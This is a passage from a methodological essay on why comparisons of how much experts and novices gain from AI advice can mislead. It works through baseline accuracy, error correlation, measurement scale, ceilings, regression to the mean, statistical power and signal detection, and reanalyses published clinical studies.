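| Final accuracy | 60% | 90% |

The experts are very good at judging the advice. The novices are slightly worse than chance, because they switch in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 35% of those where it is right. A test of whether the AI's effect on accuracy differs between the groups would still find no difference.

The novices gain anyway because the AI is much more accurate than they are, so even careless switching to its answer helps. The experts are only as accurate as the AI, so switching at random would gain them nothing, and their whole gain has to come from telling right advice from wrong.

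A gap in baseline accuracy can also hide a difference in how experts and novices respond to explanations. If an explanation raises RAIR by 10 percentage points for novices and 25 for experts, it can still add four points of accuracy in both groups. The experts' response is two and a half times as strong, but they have far fewer mistakes to correct. Finding no difference in accuracy gains therefore doesn't show that experts and novices respond to explanations alike.

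### How the AI's accuracy changes the ranking

The table gives the gains at four levels of AI accuracy, which researchers set by choosing the items. It assumes that people's RAIR and RSR stay the same at all four levels, but people may well switch less once they notice that an AI makes many mistakes.

| AI accuracy | Novices, same behaviour as experts | Experts, same behaviour as novices | Novices, weak judgement | Experts, strong judgement |
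|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 | −6.0 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| 60% | +12.0 | −2.4 | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| 80% | +21.0 | +4.8 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 90% | +25.5 | +8.4 | +13.8 | +13.0 |

When experts and novices respond to advice in the same way, novices benefit more from it whether the AI is poor or good. A study with a poor AI would find that advice helps novices and harms experts, while a study with a good AI would find that it helps both.

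When experts judge the advice much better than novices do, experts gain more if the AI is right on fewer than 80% of items, and novices gain more if it is right on more. An accurate AI gives little wrong advice, so experts benefit less from their skill at catching it than novices do from having more mistakes for the AI to correct.

The choice of items can also change an explanation's apparent effect. The next table shows how much accuracy changes when an explanation makes everyone ten percentage points more likely to switch.

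| AI accuracy | Novices | Experts | What a study would seem to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −3 | Explanations harm experts |
| 65% | +1.5 | −1.5 | Explanations help novices and harm experts |
| 80% | +3 | 0 | Explanations help novices |
| 90% | +4 | +1 | Explanations help everyone, novices most |

In every row, the explanation's effect on accuracy is three points better for novices than for experts. This difference is the extra switching (10%) times the gap in baseline accuracy (30 points), and the AI's accuracy cancels out. Four research teams could use the same explanation, observe the same behaviour and publish four different conclusions about expertise. If the explanation made everyone more cautious instead, all the signs would reverse, and the explanation would seem to favour experts.

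An explanation that improves people's judgement can also make a comparison of experts and novices misleading. Suppose it raises both RAIR and RSR by ten percentage points in each group. If the AI is right on 80% of items, novices gain five points in accuracy and experts gain 3.2, because novices disagree with the AI more often and so have more chances to use their improved judgement. If the AI is right on half of the items, both groups disagree with it half of the time and gain five points.

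Another advantage of the half-right, half-wrong selection that Schemmer and colleagues used for hotel reviews is that an equal improvement in judgement produces an equal gain in accuracy. But this selection doesn't remove the effect of persuasion, which still leaves experts three points behind.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

In practice, people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same items. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express the overlap with the correlation between the two sets of errors (*ρ*). The share of items that both get wrong is then higher than under independence by

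*k = ρ × √[h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)]*

If *h* and *a* stay the same, correctable and at-risk cases each become rarer by *k*, so the formula becomes

*gain = [a(1 − h) − k] × RAIR − [h(1 − a) − k] × (1 − RSR)*

When human and AI errors are correlated, the gain differs from its value under independent errors by −*k* × (RAIR + RSR − 1). The correlation doesn't change the gain for people who switch at random, because their two rates add up to 1. It reduces the gain most for people who are good at judging advice, because they have fewer disagreements to judge.

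With a correlation of 0.3, the novices and experts who both had a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 70% would gain less: 19.2 points instead of 21 for novices, and 3.4 instead of 4.8 for experts. The correlation removes 9% of the novices' gain and 30% of the experts', so the AI looks even more like a tool for novices, although neither group's behaviour has changed.

The correlation may also differ between experts and novices. If experts make mistakes mainly on ambiguous items that the AI also gets wrong, while novices make many mistakes on easy ones, experts will have fewer correctable cases than the simple formula predicts. Researchers can check this by counting the four kinds of case in each group, using only the first answers, the AI's answers and the correct answers.

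RAIR and RSR might not stay constant either. Guo and colleagues argue that when the person's and the AI's errors are strongly correlated, a larger share of the remaining disagreements are on items about which neither is confident, so there is little basis for deciding which to believe. In their model, once the correlation passes a certain threshold, no rule that combines the two answers and confidence levels can be more accurate than the better of the person and the AI alone.

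The share of an AI's evidence that people already have depends on the subject. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimated this share for people answering exam questions at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. They also show mathematically that people who don't notice the overlap count the shared evidence twice. A weak AI that mostly repeats what people already know can then make them less accurate, because they treat its agreement or disagreement as more informative than it is.

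### Published results that behaviour may not explain

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The players judged 40 videos alone. After practising with an AI that was right 75% of the time, they judged 40 more with its answer on the screen. The researchers then grouped the players by their unaided accuracy.

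| Group | Alone | With AI | Gain | Gain predicted with one RAIR (51%) and one RSR (79%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 low performers | 51% | 67% | 16 | 16 |
| 33 mid performers | 68% | 74% | 6 | 9 |
| 9 high performers | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0 |

Players who were less accurate alone gained more (a correlation of −0.59). The last column shows that the formula would produce nearly the same pattern if all three groups behaved identically, so the correlation doesn't establish that low performers welcomed the AI's help and high performers ignored it.

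Matching the low and high performers is no achievement, because the two rates can be chosen to fit two groups. The mid performers are the only real check, and the prediction for them is three points too high. The players saw the AI's answer from the start, so nobody knows their actual RAIR or RSR. The high performers may really have ignored the AI, but their unchanged accuracy is not evidence of it. They could have accepted half of its corrections and lost as many right answers as they gained. (Sorting people by a test score also makes low scorers seem to improve through luck alone.)

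Kong and colleagues measured how much of a difference in gain comes from the mix of cases. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 crowd workers in ChatBench, an experiment in which workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after chatting with one of two language models. Workers gained about 25 points with GPT-4o, which was right on 88% of the questions, and about 17 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, which was right on 79%.

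To explain the eight-point difference, Kong and colleagues sorted the answers into the four kinds of case and, pooling both models' data, calculated how often people ended up right in each. They applied these shared rates to each model's own mix of cases, which reproduced about 93% of the difference (95% confidence interval 68% to 148%). They also tested directly whether people had treated the two models differently and found no sign that they had (*p* = 0.92). GPT-4o helped people more, mainly because it was right more often when they were wrong.

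That study compared different AIs used by similar people. Researchers could do the same calculation with experts and novices in place of the two models, to find out how much of a difference in gain would remain if both groups had responded to each kind of case in the same way. The result would still be uncertain, because experts and novices may have made their mistakes on different items within each kind of case.

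A gap in baselines can also make some people look easier to mislead. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 258 people planned trips at three levels of complexity, with two kinds of uncertainty. When the AI gave wrong advice, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the six conditions. Complexity seemed to matter a great deal (*p* < 0.001), which could suggest that people are much less able to resist wrong advice on complex tasks.

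But people had been about as inaccurate on these tasks before they saw the advice. Their average accuracy fell only 1.6 points, from 47.3% to 45.7%. Once Liu adjusted for the accuracy of first answers, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (*p* = 0.12). Complexity may still have made people a little more vulnerable, but most of the apparent effect existed before the AI gave any advice.

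Liu also analysed two experiments in which the baselines happened to match. In one, 244 lay people made judgements about art. In the other, 223 people working in dermatology, with 15.5 years of experience on average, judged skin conditions. Each group judged 24 cases, five of which the AI got wrong.

| | Lay people, art | Professionals, dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| First accuracy when the AI was wrong | 51.2% | 51.0% |
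| Final accuracy when the AI was wrong | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| RAIR | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| RSR | 66.6% | 85.1% |

Wrong advice lowered the lay people's accuracy by 17 points and the professionals' by seven. Baseline accuracy cannot explain this difference, so the two groups did behave differently. The professionals also accepted far less of the right advice, so they were harder to persuade in general. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 95%, and those of the lay people to 97%, so neither group judged the advice better than someone who switches at random. Since the two groups did different tasks, it is not clear that expertise made the professionals harder to persuade.

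### Ear diagnosis at three levels of experience

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed the same 100 photographs of eardrums to three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents. The clinicians classified each photograph as showing a perforated eardrum (chronic otitis media), fluid behind the eardrum (otitis media with effusion) or neither. Three months later, they saw the same photographs in a random order, this time with the diagnosis of an AI that was right on 95 of the 100. They saw no explanation or confidence score, so the study measures the effect of the AI's answer alone.

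| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Gain in points | 11.0 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| Share of errors removed | 52% | 82% | 71% |
| Share of the distance to the AI's accuracy closed | 67% | 96% | 79% |

In percentage points, junior residents gained the most. By either of the other two measures, senior residents did. Professors come last by all three.

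The accuracy gap between professors and junior residents narrowed from 24.3 points to 3.1, and Yi and colleagues conclude that AI support is most valuable for less experienced clinicians. But an AI this accurate would narrow the gap almost as much if everyone responded to it in the same way. Across all 13 clinicians, RAIR was about 85% and RSR about 70%. If every group had had exactly those rates, the formula shows that professors would have gained 16 points, senior residents 27 and junior residents 36, narrowing the gap to 4.3 points.

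### Working out RAIR and RSR from the published counts

Yi and colleagues don't report RAIR or RSR, but their counts limit the possible values. The AI was wrong on five photographs, so the three professors made 15 readings of those photographs. If *x* of these readings were at-risk, meaning that the professor's first diagnosis was right, then both the professor and the AI were wrong in the other 15 − *x*. The professors' first diagnosis was wrong in 64 readings altogether, so the number of correctable cases is 64 − (15 − *x*), or 49 + *x*.

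Yi and colleagues also report that the professors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 76 readings. These include all correctable and at-risk cases, plus any in which the professor and the AI were both wrong but chose different diagnoses, which is possible with three options. The numbers fit only if *x* is 12 or 13. Similar reasoning gives the ranges for the residents, whose counts allow more possible values.

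| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable cases | 61–62 | 163–168 | 214–219 |
| RAIR | 77–79% | 90–93% | 82–84% |
| At-risk cases | 12–13 | 13–18 | 11–16 |
| RSR | 85–92% | 65–88% | 40–62% |

Senior residents made the best use of correct advice, and professors kept a larger share of their right answers than junior residents did. These ranges reflect only what can't be determined from the published counts. They don't include statistical uncertainty, which is large for RSR because all the at-risk cases come from the same five photographs. If the professors gave up two of 13 right answers and the junior residents five of 13, the difference could easily be chance. If the numbers were one of 12 and nine of 15, which the counts also allow, the difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

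When clinicians in Yi and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. Professors had less reason to accept it than junior residents did, because the AI was right in only 80–82% of their disagreements, compared with 91–93% of the junior residents'. But the professors' lower RAIR suggests that they were also somewhat more reluctant to accept correct advice.

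Yi and colleagues also report that professors who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in the end 42% of the time, and junior residents only 17%. Here too, the groups had different chances of being right. If clinicians had chosen at random which advice to reject and then kept their first diagnosis, professors would have been right in 16–17% of those cases and junior residents in 5–7%. Both groups were right at least two and a half times as often as that. The junior residents' low RSR is therefore better evidence of a weakness than their 17% accuracy after rejecting advice.

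### Changes of mind that the AI probably did not cause

The clinicians gave their first answers three months before they saw the AI's diagnosis, so the study is not a sequential design in the usual sense. They took a median of three seconds per photograph in both sessions and probably didn't remember their first answers. A change of diagnosis may therefore reflect the AI's influence, something they learned in the meantime, or chance variation between two quick looks. Everyone worked without the AI first, so we can't separate these causes by comparing session orders.

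Clinicians did change their minds for other reasons. In 46 readings, they replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and in 33 of those, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation from one reading to the next.

These changes violate the formula's assumption that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it, and they affect the groups unequally. They account for 13 or 14 of the professors' 15 harmful changes and lowered the professors' accuracy by four to five points. If only the readings in which the first diagnosis differed from the AI's are counted, the professors gained about 15.5 points instead of 11.0. That would close about 95% of the accuracy gap with the AI, compared with 99–102% for senior residents and about 85% for junior residents, so the professors would no longer rank last.

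However, this adjustment makes everyone's reliance on the AI look better than it was. It removes harmful changes that the AI probably didn't cause, but keeps helpful ones that would have happened on a second look anyway. There were also only three professors, so one of them having a bad day could account for much of the pattern. Having each clinician read half of the photographs again without the AI would show how often a second look alone changes diagnoses in each direction.

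## Measurement scale, ceilings, noise and the label "expert"

In the ear study, whether junior or senior residents seemed to gain the most from the AI depended on the unit of measurement. A test that is too easy for experts can also hide their gain, and luck on a short test can make people who score badly appear to gain.

### Points, errors and log-odds

Suppose an explanation raises novices' accuracy from 50% to 60% and experts' from 85% to 92%. Novices gain more percentage points (10 versus 7), but experts eliminate a larger share of their errors (47% versus 20%), going from 15 errors per hundred items to 8.

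Statisticians often use another scale, log-odds. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50% accuracy and have no upper or lower limit. Adding a given amount to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

| | Novices | Experts |
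|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% → 60% | 85% → 92% |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 7 |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 47% |
| Odds of a right answer | 1.0 → 1.5 | 5.7 → 11.5 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Researchers can choose a scale without noticing, because their statistical method sets it. A *t*-test on accuracy scores compares gains in points. Logistic regression, the usual model for right-or-wrong answers, compares them in log-odds. Two teams could therefore analyse the same data correctly and disagree about whether experts or novices benefited more.

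*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which the choice of scale matters. Without AI assistance, 49.5% of less educated participants and 64.7% of more educated ones found the root cause of a problem. With it, 84.1% and 88.1% did. The less educated group gained 11.2 percentage points more, a statistically significant difference. But the failure rate fell by almost the same fraction in both groups (69% and 66%). In log-odds, the gains were 1.69 and 1.40, a difference that would not be significant if the four groups were about equal in size. Graded scores for writing and content also converged, so the evidence for a narrower gap does not depend on this one outcome.

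Reviews of the medical literature often report absolute gains, in points. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, for example, concludes that less experienced readers generally show the greatest absolute gains. This helps a hospital see where AI will prevent the most missed fractures. But, as the gain formula shows, a larger absolute gain doesn't mean that less experienced readers use the AI better.

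### Differences that survive a change of scale

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) considers a memory experiment in which the chance of recalling an item falls faster in one condition than in another. Psychologists who study forgetting want to know how fast people lose information, but nobody knows exactly how stored information translates into a chance of recall. Loftus draws four plausible curves linking the two. With two of them, people lose information faster in the condition where recall falls faster. With the third, they lose it equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, they lose it faster in the other condition.

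Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example that they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes for someone going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes for someone going 60. Similarly, nobody knows whether an explanation has to improve someone's understanding more to raise their score from 50% to 60% or from 85% to 92%.

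Some differences, which Loftus calls crossover interactions, hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. If an explanation makes novices more accurate and experts less accurate, no change of scale can make the two effects equal. The same is true if novices start behind the experts and finish ahead of them. If both groups start at the same accuracy, whichever finishes higher has gained more on any such scale, which is a good reason to look for experts and novices with similar baselines.

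Even a crossover may not mean that experts and novices behaved differently. In the earlier example, both groups became more willing to switch by the same amount, which helped novices and harmed experts.

Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychologists and checked textbooks and journal articles, and found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of the problem. Researchers who study AI advice can address it by reporting results in both points and log-odds. If the group that gained more differs between the two scales, the data are inconclusive.

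### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling is the most visible form of the scale problem. If a test is so easy that experts already get nearly everything right, they have almost no room to improve, and the test can fail to detect the benefit of a useful explanation.

Suppose an explanation triples everyone's odds of a right answer, and experts' odds are always nine times those of novices. The table shows the results on three tests that differ only in difficulty. The questions are open-ended, such as naming a diagnosis, so guessing rarely helps.

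| Test | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50.0% → 75.0% (+25.0) | 90.0% → 96.4% (+6.4) |
| Medium | 16.1% → 36.6% (+20.5) | 63.4% → 83.9% (+20.5) |
| Hard | 10.0% → 25.0% (+15.0) | 50.0% → 75.0% (+25.0) |

A researcher who used the easy test would report that explanations mainly help novices, because experts could not have gained more than ten points even from a perfect explanation. With the hard test, the researcher would report that explanations mainly help experts, because novices score so close to the floor that even tripling their odds produces few right answers.

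Gains in log-odds would be equal on all three tests, but only because the example assumes that explanations multiply everyone's odds by the same amount. Changing the scale doesn't help when experts get every item right without the AI, because we can't tell from their scores how much an explanation could have helped them.

Researchers can avoid a ceiling by choosing items on which both groups make a fair number of mistakes in a pilot study. They should then measure the baseline again with new participants. The pilot experts missed some of those items by chance, so other experts will find the selected items easier than the pilot suggested.

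A difference between two people is not enough to establish a ceiling effect. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI assistance, while one with 15 years and a higher unaided score did not. The paper reasonably suggests a ceiling effect, but the two could differ for many other reasons, including chance.

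### Regression to the mean

Many researchers divide people by their scores without the AI and then compare how much each group improves. Because of regression to the mean, which also complicated the logic study, the low group will tend to score higher on new items and the high group lower, even if the AI has no effect.

Suppose everyone in a study has a true accuracy of 65%. Each person answers 12 items, and the researchers put those who get seven or fewer right in a "low" group and everyone else in a "high" group. Both groups then answer new items, still without AI.

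| | First 12 items | New items | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 51.7% | 65.0% | +13.3 |
| High group | 74.5% | 65.0% | −9.5 |

The groups differ only in luck. If an AI raised everyone's accuracy on the new items by ten points, the low group would seem to gain 23 points and the high group half a point. A researcher could easily conclude that the AI helps weak performers and does nothing for strong ones.

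In real studies, people differ in skill as well as luck. On average, someone's distance from the group's mean on new items is

*reliability × their distance from the mean on the first items*

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. With 12 items and an accuracy of 65%, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 14 points. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is about 34%. Someone who scored 20 points below the mean would score about seven points below it on new items, a 13-point improvement without any help.

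Longer tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. The Stall Catchers experiment grouped players by their unaided scores on 40 videos. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that up to six points of the low performers' 16-point gain could have occurred without any AI. High performers could have fallen by up to nine points without it, so they may have benefited from the AI even though their score stayed at 88%.

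In a sequential study, people answer the same items twice. Someone who ignores the AI will mostly repeat their first answers, including the lucky guesses, so their score does not drift towards the mean. But luck in the first answers still affects how much people gain from the AI. Suppose two people each have a true accuracy of 65%, but one happens to get six of 12 items right and the other gets nine. The AI is right on 75% of the items. If both people correct 40% of their mistakes when the AI is right and keep 80% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, the first can expect to gain 12.5 points and the second 3.75. These are real gains on those 12 items, but they don't show that the first person would gain more from the AI next time.

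Groups based on job title or training don't have this problem, because test scores don't determine who is in each group. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) overlook this in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*. They grouped 17 radiologists in Singapore by training and suggest that regression to the mean might explain why the less experienced ones improved more with AI, but they also treat the larger improvement as a real advantage of AI for beginners. If regression to the mean were the cause, those radiologists would have improved without AI too.

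### Who benefits among 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to separate skill from luck. It analyses data from 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a rib fracture. One group of 107 radiologists judged 30 patients with AI and 30 others without it. The other 33 judged 60 patients each, both with and without AI, with two weeks between sessions. The AI gave a probability for each finding but no explanation.

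Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between each answer and the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists. A radiologist's benefit is the amount by which the AI reduced this error. After adjusting for noise in the individual results, they found benefits from −1.3 to 1.4 points, so the AI reduced error for some radiologists and increased it for others.

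They first tried to predict the benefit from experience, using years of practice, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools. None of these predicted it, alone or combined. When the combined model ranked the radiologists by predicted benefit, the top half improved by 0.07 points and the bottom half by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a half that improved by 0.47 from a half that got worse by 0.36.

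They then tested whether radiologists' unaided skill predicted how much AI helped them. If a radiologist happened to judge one patient badly without AI, that error would both lower their measured skill and raise their apparent benefit. Yu and colleagues therefore measured benefit on one patient and skill on all the others, and repeated this for every patient. Noise in measured skill also makes a real relationship between skill and benefit look weaker than it is, so they divided the estimated slope by the reliability of the skill measure.

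With these corrections, less skilled radiologists did not benefit significantly more overall. The relationship was significant for three of the 15 findings, but for none after correcting for the number of tests. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same patients for both measurements, a strong relationship appeared (*p* < 0.001), and each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of benefit. They show that using the same patients twice produced this relationship.

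The result is a good reason to doubt studies that find a large advantage for weak performers without separating the items. It is weaker evidence that experience and skill make no difference. The 95% confidence intervals for the two halves in the experience analysis extend about 0.3 points on either side, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The AI also barely improved the radiologists' average error, and a better AI might have helped the weaker ones more.

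### A reanalysis with more radiologists

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists in the same dataset. Martin counted a judgement as right if the radiologist and the expert panel were on the same side of 50%, and again measured skill on other patients. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy gained slightly more, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052). It became stronger when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 points more (*p* = 0.005). Better-calibrated radiologists also gained more than others who were equally accurate. An earlier study Martin co-wrote found the same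 two patterns among online participants classifying images.

This second result reflects confidence as well as skill. Martin calculates calibration from accuracy, so two radiologists with the same calibration but different accuracy usually differ in confidence too. If both are overconfident by the same amount, the less accurate radiologist is also less confident, and may gain more from the AI because they are more willing to listen to it.

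Martin's result also doesn't contradict that of Yu and colleagues. In a subsample of 140 radiologists chosen to resemble theirs, the estimate was 0.4 points instead of 0.7 and was not significant (*p* = 0.195). The two estimates differ by less than the subsample estimate's standard error. Together, the analyses suggest that less accurate radiologists probably gain a little more from this AI than more accurate ones do, but the difference is much smaller than a study that doesn't separate skill from luck would imply.

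### "Significant for novices, not for experts"

A *p*-value of 0.195 may not mean something very different from one of 0.005. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains why, using *p*-values of 0.2 and 0.005. The first corresponds to an estimate 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the second to an estimate 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the two estimates came from separate experiments of the same size, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which could easily be chance.

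Researchers who test experts and novices separately often make this mistake. Goh and colleagues asked radiologists to look for cancer in 500 mammograms without AI, then in the same mammograms with AI a month later. The AI gave risk scores and a heatmap.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 75.8% | 78.9% | 3.1 | 0.005 |
| 4 senior residents | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 | 0.002 |
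| 4 consultants | 82.3% | 83.9% | 1.6 | 0.24 |

They conclude that AI particularly benefits residents, but they don't report a test of whether the residents' gains differ from the consultants' gain. In a rough test based on their published intervals and *p*-values, neither difference is significant. Junior residents gained 1.5 points more than consultants (standard error about 1.6), and senior residents gained 2.7 points more (standard error about 1.9).

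The larger of two gains can be statistically insignificant while the smaller is significant. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 50 junior radiologists improved from an average score of 593 to 613 with AI, and 29 senior radiologists improved from 599 to 616. Only the seniors' improvement was significant, although it was three points smaller. Comparing *p*-values would suggest that AI helps only seniors.

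Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this error in 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of the articles, researchers had compared two effects in a way that could lead to the error. They made it at least once in 79 of these and tested the difference properly in the other 78. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues judged that about a third of the faulty comparisons would have been significant with the proper test, but that the error may have had serious consequences in the rest.

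### How many people an interaction needs

Researchers avoid the proper test partly because it rarely gives a clear answer. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the number in its title in two steps. Suppose half of the *N* participants see an explanation, half of each group are experts, and individual scores have a standard deviation of *σ*.

*standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N*

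*standard error of the difference between experts and novices = 4σ ÷ √N*

The standard error of the difference in effect between the groups is twice that of the average effect, because the difference combines four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, instead of two averages, each from half. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the difference with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many participants.

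For example, suppose an explanation raises novices' scores by five points and experts' by three, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, about the same as in the tutoring study. Researchers would need about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of four points. They would need about 4,500 people, half of them experts, for the same chance of detecting the two-point difference between the groups.

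The factor of 16 depends on how much the effect differs between novices and experts. If an explanation adds six points for novices and two for experts, the difference is as large as the average effect, and the factor is four. If it adds eight points for novices and nothing for experts, detecting the difference takes the same sample size as detecting the average effect. An ordinary study can therefore detect a large difference between the groups but not a modest one.

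A study with an 80% chance of detecting an explanation's average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference between experts and novices half as large as that effect. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference, because only an exaggerated result can reach significance. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that across 159 psychology studies, the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. Having each person work both with and without the explanation would considerably increase the chance of detecting a difference.

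Having few experts also makes comparisons with novices less precise. A study with 180 novices and 20 experts measures the difference between them about as precisely as one with 36 of each. Novices can also reduce precision if their scores vary a lot. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of chest imaging studies, found that less experienced physicians benefited more in some studies and more experienced physicians in others. In one study where the less experienced group did not improve significantly, the researchers thought that its members varied too much for the test to detect a benefit. With samples this small, studies would produce conflicting results about who benefits even if the true effects were the same in all of them.

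### Credentials or measured skill

Researchers have to decide who counts as an expert before they can test for differences between groups. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review, classifies readers with under five years of experience as low-experience and those with ten or more as high-experience. Many of its studies had only one reader in a given group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, reports that sensitivity improved by 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior readers. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because studies define "junior" differently and the senior figure comes from a single study.

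Credentials can also be a poor guide to accuracy. The 111 radiologists in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* had almost the same average score without AI whether they were junior (593), intermediate (597) or senior (599). In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction*, six radiologists looked for early signs of failure in transplanted organs. Their accuracy without AI did not differ significantly between seniors and juniors, and some juniors did better than some seniors.

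If grouping people by credentials puts some in the wrong group, a real difference between experts and novices looks smaller. Suppose skilled people gain ten points less from an explanation than unskilled people do, but 30% of those labelled "expert" are unskilled and 30% of those labelled "novice" are skilled. The labelled groups will then differ by only four points.

Measured skill avoids such errors, but it needs many items and applies only to the task at hand. It also maximizes the gap in baseline accuracy and the distortions that gap causes. Groups defined by credentials sometimes have similar baselines, which makes a difference in their gains more informative. In the transplant study, senior radiologists benefited more from the AI than their juniors did, although both groups started at about the same level. With six people this may well be chance, but the same result in a larger study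 would suggest that seniority affects how people use an AI's advice, not just how many mistakes they have to correct.

Accuracy may also miss the kind of expertise that matters most for explanations. A person can be good at recognising a disease in an image without being able to explain the diagnosis, and so may be no better than a novice at finding a flaw in written reasoning, while someone who knows the theory may spot the flaw but misjudge more images. A study could recruit people by their credentials, measure their accuracy on a separate set of items, and test whether they can tell sound explanations from faulty ones, to see which of the three predicts who benefits from explanations.

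## Measures that adjust for what each group could have achieved

Several methods are meant to remove the effect of baseline accuracy from comparisons between experts and novices. One way to check them is to apply each to two groups that treat advice identically. Suppose again that the AI is right on 80% of items, novices on 50% and experts on 80%, and that both groups' errors are independent of the AI's. Both groups correct 60% of their mistakes when the AI is right (RAIR) and keep 70% of their right answers when it is wrong (RSR). In the earlier example, these novices gained 21 points and these experts gained 4.8.

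When experts and novices respond to advice in the same way, a measure of their response should give both groups the same score. Their scores for decision quality can still differ, because a response that suits one group can be a poor choice for the other.

### Signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. According to *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), the theory treats a person's ability to tell signal from noise and their general readiness to report a signal as separate quantities. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Correct advice is the signal and wrong advice is the noise, so following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. In a yes/no task, the hit rate is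 therefore RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less believable to the person receiving it. Right advice seems more believable on average than wrong advice, but the two overlap, and the person follows any advice believable enough to pass their threshold. Discrimination (*d′*) is the distance between the average believability of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. Response bias (*c*) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

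*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 30% becomes −0.52. Both groups in the example therefore have a *d′* of about 0.78 and a *c* of 0.14. The value of *c* is positive when people lean towards rejecting advice and negative when they lean towards accepting it.

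The table applies the formulas to this pair and to two other examples from the section on baseline accuracy.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Both groups, with a merely persuasive explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Novices with weak judgement | 35% | 40% | −0.13 | 0.32 |
| Experts with strong judgement | 80% | 17.5% | 1.78 | 0.05 |

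The persuasive explanation raised novices' accuracy by three points and left experts' unchanged, but its only effect in this analysis is to shift the threshold by the same amount in both groups. Although the weak and strong judges each gained ten points of accuracy, they differ in *d′*.

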